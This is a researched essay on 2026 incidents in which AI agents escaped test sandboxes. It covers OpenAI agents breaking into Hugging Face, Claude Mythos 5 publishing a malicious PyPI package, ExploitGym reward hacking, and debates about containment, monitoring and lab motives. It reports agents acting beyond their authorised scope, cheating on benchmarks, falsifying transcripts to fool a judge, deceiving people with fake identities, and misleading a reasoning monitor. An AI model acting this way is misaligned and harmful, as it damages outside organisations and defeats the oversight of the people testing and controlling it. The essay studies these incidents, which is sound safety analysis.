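If open internet access were the whole explanation, the models should have misbehaved at more similar rates. The comparison is rough because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The other five models may also not have been capable enough to misbehave in these ways. Even so, these figures are hard to explain without some difference between the models.

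The next table compares the main cases.

| Case | Did the model know the boundary? | Did it break a barrier to get out? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Yes, in many agents' own reasoning | Yes, using unknown flaws | Hugging Face's staff |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Suspected it early, then dismissed the idea | No, the connection was open | The session timed out |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Knew the company was real, assumed it was in scope | No | Not the model, which never stopped because the target was real |
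| Anthropic, research model | Only late in the run | No | The model stopped itself |
| Meta | Not public | No, a testing error gave it access | Not public |
| Moonshot | Not public | Probably not | Not public |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Unclear | No, AISI allowed access | AISI's security staff, after a maintainer had refused the code |

### Anthropic changes its mind

On 30 July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that the real internet was part of a simulation. Practitioners who repeated this in August were relying on the developer's own interpretation. Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in early September, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs. It now saw two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that they should stop,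 and recklessness.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that case in the same depth.

The most worrying of the four involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Early on, the model noted that doing this on the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the registry was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

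In the first of several tests of that belief, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. The gap looks bad for the model, but it is partly excusable because the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and the copies had not. A person whose employer had said the same thing would also have discounted some odd details.

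A second experiment is more convincing because it kept the context and changed only the evidence. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the registry was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, the model wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

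Only telling Mythos 5 outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the reruns. A reminder of which systems were in scope worked 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction.

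The other models did better, but not as well as Anthropic had suggested in July. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had been the main source of Anthropic's optimism because it stopped once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic reran the transcript, the model continued the attack on most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

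These experiments have limits. Anthropic used AI models to grade most of the results, and simulated what would have happened after each change. Its tools for reading the model's internal state gave only weak evidence that the model was less sure than it sounded. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. Still, a company has little reason to invent evidence that its own model was reckless, and the new finding contradicts a more flattering one it had already published. OpenAI also changed its description of the Hugging Face hack from a cyber incident to "misaligned behaviour", according to Hermes.

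### How both explanations can be true

A failed barrier explains how an agent reached a real company, but not why it attacked once it was there. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, but it also says that Claude should behave well when other layers of protection fail.

Practitioners already apply this standard to people. If a penetration tester goes outside the agreed scope and copies an unrelated company's customer database, the client who left the network open has made a mistake, but so has the tester. Antani and Peña both recommended treating agents as insider threats, with limited permissions and a log of every action. That is good advice, and it makes sense only if an agent might do something it shouldn't.

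The agents arguably did what their testers asked. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American. She thought talk of rogue AI hid the human decisions behind the incidents. This view fits Anthropic's tests fairly well, since the prompts told Claude to find a flag but didn't specify which systems were in scope.

It fits OpenAI's test much less well. Alexander Barry, who had studied ExploitGym for the research group Epoch AI, obtained part of the benchmark's standard prompt from its creators. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* explains that each task names one flaw in one program, and that an exploit counts only if it actually uses that flaw. Barry therefore found it hard to imagine that a model attacking an unrelated company was following its instructions, unless OpenAI had substantially changed the usual set-up.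 OpenAI has not published its prompt, so it may have done so. But the agents' reasoning, which outside investigators read in August, supports Barry's view.

Barry was also less surprised by the cheating because some of the benchmark's tasks were probably impossible. Its creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of the tasks were solvable in the standard configuration, since some real flaws can crash a program but can't give an attacker control of it. An agent that had spent days on an impossible task might well have realized this. That helps explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, though Barry did not think it excused the hacking.

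The low number of incidents is a better argument for the sceptics. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe as the four incidents, which involved seven runs. But this count reflects both how rarely a model had access to the open internet during a hacking task it couldn't finish and how it behaved when it did. Anthropic recreated such a situation with an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the real-world rate could be lower.

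Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, thought it significant that several developers had the same problem despite huge incentives to avoid it. The number of developers is weaker evidence of a widespread containment problem than it seems, because the tests that went wrong at Anthropic and Meta both involved the firm Irregular, whose practices could explain both failures. This overlap matters less for the evidence about how the models behave, because each lab trains its own.

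### How much of it was new?

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, argued in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that self-running attacks are the norm. He traced them back to the Morris worm, which a Cornell student released in 1988. He was mainly attacking vendors who claim that only AI can stop attacks at "machine speed", and he has a strong case on speed because WannaCry infected millions of systems without anyone directing it.

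But WannaCry spread by a method built into it, and patching the flaw it exploited protected a machine completely. OpenAI's agents switched methods when one stopped working, as when they rebuilt their message board. A defender facing that kind of attacker has to close many routes instead of one.

The claim that nothing was new depends a lot on what one compares:

| What happened | Precedent | Was it new in 2026? |
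|---|---|---|
| An agent left its test environment | Horizon3.ai's prototype in 2019 | No |
| It got into real systems with weak or default passwords | The same prototype | No |
| It attacked the test's own machinery to win | Armadin's agent | No, though the date of that test is not public |
| It escaped through unknown flaws and broke into a well-known company | None that these practitioners described | Apparently |
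| Hundreds of agents shared discoveries and divided the work | None that these practitioners described | Apparently |
| It used fake identities to deceive a real person, unprompted | None that AISI had seen | Yes, for AISI |

Antani's comparison therefore fits OpenAI's incidents less well than Anthropic's, in which Claude mostly used basic techniques. Even for Anthropic's incidents, it leaves out the models' persistence. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

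Barry's judgement for Epoch AI gives the sceptics better support on how skilled the agents were. He compared the Hugging Face hack with what people already knew about Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that the hack did not require a jump in cyber capability. People who had followed those models' test results should not have raised their estimate of AI hacking skill much in July.

Barry's baseline was itself recent, though, since no model had completed AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A penetration tester who had last looked closely at AI agents in 2024 would have had a lot to catch up on. Barry's conclusion is also only about capability, and someone can accept it and still be alarmed that the agents chose to use what they could do.

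Tests had also shown the cheating before the public learned what caused the hack. On the day of OpenAI's admission, AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cyber evaluations, according to Axios. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, agreed that models had gamed tests before, but said the consequences were becoming more serious as the models improved. This seems the fairest version of the "old news" argument, because it recognizes that behavior which used to spoil test scores can now damage an outside business.

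### Would better isolation be enough?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack, said that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will look hard for holes. Hanson, a speaker at Black Hat, went further and said the escapes showed, in SC Media's words, "the futility of trying to keep agents caged". By 30 September the debate was prominent enough that Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out to assess both sides in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

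Some evidence supports Cotra. A researcher at Trail of Bits, a security company, found that GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape from ordinary virtual machines, and concluded that a virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Schneier (2026) quoted the result approvingly in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. A year or two earlier, many engineers who called for basic isolation would have meant a virtual machine. The labs can fairly be blamed for open connections and missing monitors, but the standard advice on isolation also needs revising.

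Hanson's conclusion doesn't follow, though. In the Anthropic and Meta incidents, nobody had closed off the agents' environment, so the incidents don't show how well a closed environment works. Labs can also physically disconnect a test from the internet, which leaves an agent far fewer routes to try. But agents often need to download software, so a test without internet access may underestimate what they can do. Cotra's argument also assumes that the agents' motivations stay the same while their skill grows.

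The practitioners' strongest recommendation is to monitor tests. "You just don't test without monitoring," Martin said. Wallach cited the French lab Mistral as a good example, because it noticed its Large 4 model trying to operate beyond its test environment and cut it off. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of discovering the problem, but by then the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days.

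Anthropic's tests show that a model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as the model itself. The company's new system for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a separate monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

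Isolation also helps much less once a model is used outside the laboratory. A company that wants an agent to repair its website has to give it access to the website, and usually to the internet as well. The company's position is then more like AISI's than OpenAI's, because its agent can reach systems it should not touch. The first of OpenAI's agents to attack its surroundings was working on a spreadsheet, so an agent can do this without being told to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to do so in ordinary use, with the normal safeguards running, and that may be true of Claude.

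## What do game and puzzle designers notice in these reports?

Game and puzzle designers tend to ask whether a test was fair before they blame the player. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, which had a serious fault. About a third of its tasks probably had no solution, and an agent that correctly reported this would have scored nothing. This makes the cheating easier to understand, but the testers had told the agents which solutions counted, and the agents didn't follow those instructions.

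Very few people have published this kind of analysis. The main example is by the writer David Spies. The rest are a few accounts by people who write puzzles or let AI agents play small games. This evidence can't show what game developers as a group think.

### Rules and routes

Players look for the easiest route to a reward, so studios use human testers and automated players to find unplanned routes before release. When an AI gets a high score by such a route, this is called reward hacking.

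The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves. Suppose a programmer builds a version that doesn't enforce the size rule and scores players on how few moves they make. An agent that notices the mistake can finish in 19 moves.

The agent broke the size rule if the programmer had explained it; otherwise, it found a good solution to a badly described puzzle. A fair puzzle therefore lets the player know which solutions are allowed, though the designer doesn't have to state every rule. vEnhance, who writes for puzzle hunts, has described leaving rules implied where test solvers could guess them. Test solvers also show whether anyone can finish the puzzle.

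Designers also check how a player won. In *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, the game's designer first made sure that no hints had leaked to the model, and would have distrusted a solution on the first attempt. The result was more convincing because the model had tried and revised several ideas, which a score alone would not have shown. Appen's *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* describes an agent that searched for the commands from a speedrun that matched its benchmark task (a speedrun is a record of someone finishing a game as fast as possible).

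### How ExploitGym works

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Huang (2026) notes in *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* that the first public release has 869 tasks.

For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to use these to write an exploit that runs code on a separate target machine and retrieves a flag. Real programs usually have other flaws too, so retrieving the flag doesn't prove that the agent used the one described. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the record of the attempt and fails it if the first agent got in some other way.

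The judges marked many attempts as failures. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them without using the flaw it was given. Claude Mythos Preview did the same for 69 of its 226. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it decided that the given flaw could not be exploited and looked for a completely different way in.

Wang and colleagues published these results in May 2026, two months before the hack, and treated them as a sign of capability. The results were also an early sign of propensity, since some agents left the intended route when they thought it was blocked. This evidence is imperfect because an agent that moves to a neighbouring flaw may believe it is still following the rule.

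Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit. Some of the Linux tasks came from a competition in which people had already exploited the flaws, but many others had no known solution. They later estimated that 60 to 70% of the 869 tasks were solvable, which would leave roughly 260 to 350 with no solution.

The estimate assumes that the programs' standard defences are switched off. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, Barry pointed out that OpenAI might have run the harder version, in which even more tasks would be impossible. OpenAI should have known about the problem, since two of its employees co-wrote the paper.

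### Was it a bad puzzle?

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Spies examined ExploitGym and concluded that it was bad puzzle design. He objected that its creators knew about the unintended solutions but "patched on an LLM to judge after the fact" instead of removing them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, further argued that an agent that sees two ways into a program has to guess which one the designers intended, so it can either accept a 50% risk of failure or steal the answer key.

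Each task named the flaw to use, so Alexander was wrong that the agent had to guess. OpenAI could have changed the standard prompt, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that the agents' instructions also made the requirement clear and warned that other approaches would fail. Later in the same post, Alexander accepted that the agents had not done what they were told.

Spies's own complaint is harder to dismiss, but his remedy of removing every unintended solution isn't practical. The creators would have had to find and fix all the other exploitable flaws in hundreds of real programs. Using a judge was much easier and seems to have measured cheating well. In a check of 58 attempts, one of the two AI judges agreed with human experts every time and the other agreed 56 times. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) likewise found that an AI judge was highly effective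 at detecting clear cases of reward hacking in programming tasks.

But a judge that catches cheating can still give agents a reason to deceive it. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their transcripts to fool a judge. OpenAI apparently never ran that judge, so the rule had bad effects without making the scores more accurate.

The agents' beliefs about the judge also created a trap that players of old adventure games would recognise. In some of those games, a player could throw away an object needed later and carry on for hours with no chance of winning. Agents that had seen a flag they obtained illegitimately thought the judge would disqualify them whatever they did next, and called themselves "poisoned". Unlike players, they could not reload an earlier save. With little left to lose, some volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own attempts but might help other agents cheat.

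### The choice facing a stuck agent

Suppose an agent's task has a 65% chance of being solvable, and the agent solves 80% of solvable tasks within its budget. If the budget has almost run out and the agent hasn't succeeded, the chance that the task is solvable falls to 0.65 × 0.2 ÷ (0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35), or about 27%, so the agent has good reason to think that more honest work is pointless.

The next table compares its options under ExploitGym's rules with its options under invented rules that give full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

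| What the agent does | Score in ExploitGym | Score under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the task is impossible | 0 | 0.73 on average |
| Cheats and is caught | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats successfully | 1 | 1 |

An agent that only maximizes its score loses nothing by cheating at this point in ExploitGym, even if the cheat has only a 1% chance of working. Under the alternative, cheating would raise its expected score only if it worked more than 73% of the time.

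The alternative would require somebody to determine which tasks are impossible, which is often as hard as solving them. It could also encourage agents to give up too soon. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw unexploitable. They solved only 7 and 12 tasks respectively, so they were probably wrong about some of the others.

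Those two models also show that an agent can stop when faced with this design. The comparison isn't exact, because their attempts lasted at most two hours, while some of OpenAI's agents had enough budget to run for days. But cheating is the better choice in the calculation above only if the agent gives no weight to its instructions or to the people it might harm. One of OpenAI's agents considered the limits of its task and overrode them: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

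If the last lock in an escape room is jammed, the owner should have checked it and should expect some players to force it. But nobody would accept the jam as an excuse for breaking into the shop next door.

Alexander was more worried that labs train models on tasks with similar faults, which teaches the models that cheating works and honest effort doesn't. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded cheating, which supports this concern. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* reported that the company is changing its training so that agents stop when a task is broken or impossible.

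### Experiments with unwinnable tests

Researchers had already seen models cheat at tasks they could not complete honestly. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), Lars Malmqvist gave three language models a text simulation of tic-tac-toe that they could not win legitimately. OpenAI's o3-mini tried to exploit the system 37.1% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the older o1. The models' attempts included altering the board and changing how the opponent played.

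When Malmqvist asked for "creative" solutions, the cheating rate across all three models rose to 77.3%. That figure is weaker evidence of a tendency to cheat, because a player asked to be creative might reasonably think unusual moves are allowed. The game was also simulated, so cheating harmed nobody.

In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, collected examples of cheating from more realistic tests. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more. Scale AI, a company that tests models, had caught models searching the internet for answers. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. So testers knew months before the hack that models looked for answers on Hugging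 Face, although those models had used a search tool rather than breaking in.

NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model knew or should have known. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a score is meaningful, and it avoids favouring models that exploit loopholes over those that respect the spirit of the instructions. But it isn't enough for judging a model's conduct, which depends on what the model understood. Spies and Barry can both be right, because Spies was mainly asking whether ExploitGym was a good test and Barry was asking whether the agents had obeyed it.

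### Where the comparison with games fails

A speedrunner who uses a glitch to walk through a wall changes only that copy of the game, but an exploit in an online game can affect other players. In *How Many Exploits Does It Take to Turn an Egg into a Legendary Roc?*, a player had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, play a browser game about hatching birds. The player asked for a stronger bird, and later for one that could beat everyone else's. Codex went from playing the game to testing its server for exploits. That server belonged to someone else, and other people were competing in the game.

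Game designers control the whole game world, so they can decide that a glitch is harmless or even keep it because players enjoy it. ExploitGym's creators could change the tasks, the prompt and the judge, but not Hugging Face or the software that OpenAI connected to its sandbox. Designers are used to treating an unexpected route as a design fault. That habit works well when they control everything the player can touch, but it can lead them to overlook what an agent will do outside the game.

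A better-designed ExploitGym would not have solved the whole problem either, since one of OpenAI's agents had already attacked its surroundings during a spreadsheet task. Impossible tasks are also common in ordinary work. A customer may ask for a refund the rules don't allow, or a manager may want a report based on data nobody collected. An agent has to cope with such requests even when no one has checked that they can be met.

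### Attitudes to AI in games

Many game developers dislike generative AI because they fear for their jobs, object to training on artists' work or think the results are poor. These opinions are about how studios should make games, so they don't show whether a developer would believe Hugging Face's logs or what they would think of ExploitGym as a puzzle. Someone who dislikes AI art might dismiss the hack as marketing or see it as further proof that AI companies are reckless.

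Both accounts of agents playing games come from people who chose to let an AI play, so they are probably more interested in AI than most people who make or play games.

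## How far does a lab's commercial interest discredit its warnings?

A lab profits when people think its models are powerful, so its claims about how powerful they are deserve less weight than a neutral party's. But the lab's commercial interest is a poor reason to discount evidence that somebody else collected. Some of the people who called the Hugging Face hack a marketing stunt discounted that evidence along with the lab's claims.

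### How a warning can sell a product

The best case for suspicion is that even an honest warning can help a lab attract investors and customers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and investors who pay that much want to own the most powerful technology in history. A warning of extinction encourages them to think they are buying it, whether or not the speaker means to sell anything. Customers may also conclude that software powerful enough to end civilisation can handle everyday tasks such as email.

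In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour similarly read the insiders' warnings as a demand for unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) extended this argument to incident reports in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, saying that stories of "rogue" agents generate press coverage and impress investors.

Warnings could also lead to rules that favour the largest companies. If governments believe AI is too dangerous for most firms to build, they might leave it to a few big ones. Scott Alexander considers this the most popular version of the theory that AI safety is a corporate plot, though he rejects every version (Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). This version has some factual support. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Anthropic has lobbied for restrictions on open models, and OpenAI has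 reportedly done the same for Chinese ones. However, OpenAI also signed a public letter in favour of open models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied seeking to ban them as a category.

Alexander replied that many of these warnings are older than the companies. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. People without a commercial interest are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or higher.

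This is good evidence that the labs' leaders believe what they say, but weaker evidence that any particular incident report is accurate, because someone who expects dangerous AI may be quick to see signs of it in an ambiguous log.

### Newton and the "marketing stunt"

Casey Newton wrote his Platformer column shortly after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the hack. He had posted on Bluesky about the escape notes an agent had reportedly left, and the hostility of the replies surprised him. Some people called the hack a marketing pitch. Others said agents have no intentions, or that the model was only imitating the hacker stories in its training data.

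Newton called the marketing theory "ridiculous" because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had broken into a partner company, and OpenAI had taken days to notice. He answered the other two objections by saying that a company whose data is being stolen won't much care whether the thief is sentient or where it got the idea. He also thought labs could be fully responsible for their models without fully controlling them.

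Newton discloses at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it could benefit from a story about OpenAI's carelessness. But readers can check the facts behind Newton's main argument without trusting him. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models within days.

Newton mostly answered anonymous Bluesky users, but some security professionals had made a better argument. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He joked that lawyers would have written his press release if he had committed felony hacking. Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, found the story "a little too clean" because it made both OpenAI and Hugging Face look good. OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while presenting itself as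 responsible, and Hugging Face could champion open collaboration.

Neither of them claimed that OpenAI had made the hack up. Hutchins called OpenAI "completely reckless" for running models with reduced safeguards, poor isolation and too little monitoring, a criticism that makes sense only if the attack happened. He also objected to how OpenAI presented the attack.

Newton considered this version too, but doubted that any publicity was worth the risk of an uncontrollable model. That reply misses Hutchins's point, because a company can describe a disaster in the most flattering way available without benefiting from it overall. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the word "rogue" moved the blame from OpenAI to its model. The harm OpenAI faced is therefore strong evidence against the idea that it staged the hack, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it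 described a real one favourably.

### Costs a lab would not choose

A costly signal is an action that someone who was bluffing would not take, because they would lose too much. Any company can say it takes safety seriously, but a company that stops work on its next product is more convincing.

The most obvious drawback of the hack was legal. In a post quoted in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* (Weiß, 2026), Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, observed that "commits multiple felonies" is not a selling point. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, thought prosecutors could plausibly accuse a lab of recklessness under the main US anti-hacking law if it switched off safeguards while a model still had a route to outside networks. They noted that an appeals court had upheld the conviction of the Morris worm's author, even though the worm spread without further direction.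 But no court had yet applied the law to a frontier AI model. The three lawyers' firm sells advice on this question, so it has its own reason to make the danger sound serious.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a suit that a public-interest law group filed on 29 September, seeking a court order against further unauthorised access. OpenAI called the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Blaming a rogue model may not help OpenAI much in court, because California law bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

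Most of this legal risk came from the hack, not from announcing it. Hugging Face had already gone to the police and had records that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI may have had little choice but to confess. The confession therefore doesn't prove that the company is unusually candid, though it does make a planned publicity stunt very unlikely.

OpenAI also lost training time. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on a podcast in July that the company had paused training after the hack. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander took this as evidence against the hype theory, since a company wouldn't invent an incident that forced it to stop training. He promised to "eat crow" if it turned out that OpenAI had needed to rearrange its chips anyway. He also noted that Altman hadn't said which models were affected. Forkast understood the pause to cover only the model that had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had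 never intended to release that model, a research prototype, so pausing it alone would have cost the company little in sales.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later answered part of the question. The company had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays" but gave no amount. In September, the company said that it had paused only "certain" training and that the large run had restarted on 28 August.

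The third cost was the delay to Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it would slow the model's development because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own safety framework required the slowdown. That makes the decision less impressive, though OpenAI could have rewritten the framework instead. That February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause training in similar circumstances.

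OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. It had never published an earlier date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington in late July, pushing for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model. The "Critical" label also advertised the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, right before explaining the label.

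OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Those restrictions make the product worse for paying customers.

OpenAI suffered larger setbacks in late September. It paused training again after agents escaped another sandbox (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it had moved 5 to 10% of its computing resources away from training (*Media Monitor*, 2026). A second escape after OpenAI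 had improved its security is poor publicity for a company that says it can control its models.

Some of these costs may still be smaller than they look. The table lists evidence that would show this.

| Cost | What is public | What would show it to be smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | A civil suit that OpenAI calls meritless | An early dismissal or a cheap settlement, with no criminal charges |
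| Training pause | Two weeks for some models, longer for the largest run | Records showing that the chips were busy with other training or already due for maintenance |
| Astra delay | Release on 3 September | A schedule from before the hack with the same date or a later one |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not released, for safety reasons | Tests showing that it was no better than the model already on sale |

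OpenAI holds most of these records. The costs are good evidence that OpenAI took the hack seriously, but outsiders can't tell how much it gave up until an auditor or a court sees the records.

### Vendors and victims have interests too

Security vendors can profit from either reading of the hack. A company that sells containment for agents gains customers among people who fear agents, and also among people who believe that ordinary controls would have stopped the attack. Readers therefore can't infer from a vendor's commercial interest which way its statements are biased.

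Readers can judge a statement better by asking whether it helps the person making it and whether anyone else can check it. Evan Peña's admission that his company's own agent tried to break out of an exercise is more believable because it could put off buyers. AISLE sells a system built around small models, so it had an interest in showing that such models could match Mythos. But it described its tests well enough for others to repeat them and find their weaknesses.

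CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings as a contractor for the company. It also belongs to an alliance of more than 40 organisations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, that promotes open AI tools for security. Newton saw the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort. Neither connection shows that CrowdStrike got anything wrong, but its approval supports OpenAI's account less than an unpaid investigator's would.

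Hugging Face, which was attacked, has a greater commercial interest in the story than most victims would. It hosts open-weight models, so it gains business when they become more popular. Alexander argued that the company was as interested in spinning the story as OpenAI was. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later shared commentary that credited the model with a "heroic stand". He also asked for $100 million to help Hugging Face's users build better defences.

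Alexander accepted that the underlying story was true but objected that GLM-5.2 hadn't defended anything, because it had analysed the logs afterwards and hadn't identified the attacker. He overstated this a little by saying that the agents got everything they wanted and left, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded, partly with its own AI tools. But he was right to separate the logs from the lesson that Delangue drew from them. Hugging Face's interest in open models is a reason to doubt that the hack proves their value, but hardly a reason to doubt that it took place.

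### Putting numbers on the discount

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

In a made-up example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a lab's agent broke into another company. The lab then announces the break-in. If it would do so 60% of the time when the claim is true and, because it enjoys the publicity, 40% of the time when the claim is false, the announcement multiplies the odds by 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, so the reader's estimate rises only to about 27%.

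Now suppose the victim publishes its own logs, which it would do 80% of the time if the claim were true and 2% of the time if it were false. Publication is therefore 40 times as likely if the claim is true, and the odds become 60 to 4, or about 94%. A reader who ignored the lab completely would reach 40 to 4, or about 91%, from the logs alone, so distrust of the lab makes very little difference once good logs are available.

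This calculation assumes that the logs are independent of the announcement. If the lab could have arranged for matching logs to appear, they prove less:

| Source of the logs | Chance of seeing them if the lab's announcement is false | Ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim collected them independently | 2% | 40 | 94% |
| The lab may have influenced them | 20% | 4 | 60% |
| The lab supplied them and could fake them easily | 80% | 1 | 27% |

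Ceylan's suspicion that both companies looked too good in effect questions whether their accounts were independent. Hugging Face reported the break-in before it knew who was responsible, so this doubt is less serious than it would be if Hugging Face had first spoken after OpenAI did.

A stronger commercial motive would raise the 40% chance that the lab would announce a break-in that never happened, which would make the announcement weaker evidence. If the lab were equally likely to make the announcement whether or not the break-in happened, the ratio would be 1 and the reader's estimate would stay at 20%. The estimate would fall below 20% only if the lab were more willing to announce false break-ins than real ones. That is hard to believe of a company that would be inviting lawsuits over a crime it hadn't committed and misleading investors shortly before a stock market listing. The objection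 that "it's just marketing" can therefore remove the weight of a lab's testimony, but it isn't evidence that the testimony is false, and it has no bearing on logs or patches that other people can check.

A lab's commercial interest is as much a reason to doubt its reassurances as its warnings, though sceptics of AI hype seem less inclined to question the reassurances. OpenAI says its normal safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs of a test modelled on the incident, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran that test, and published the result two days before Astra went on sale.

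## When does technical expertise help, and when does it mislead?

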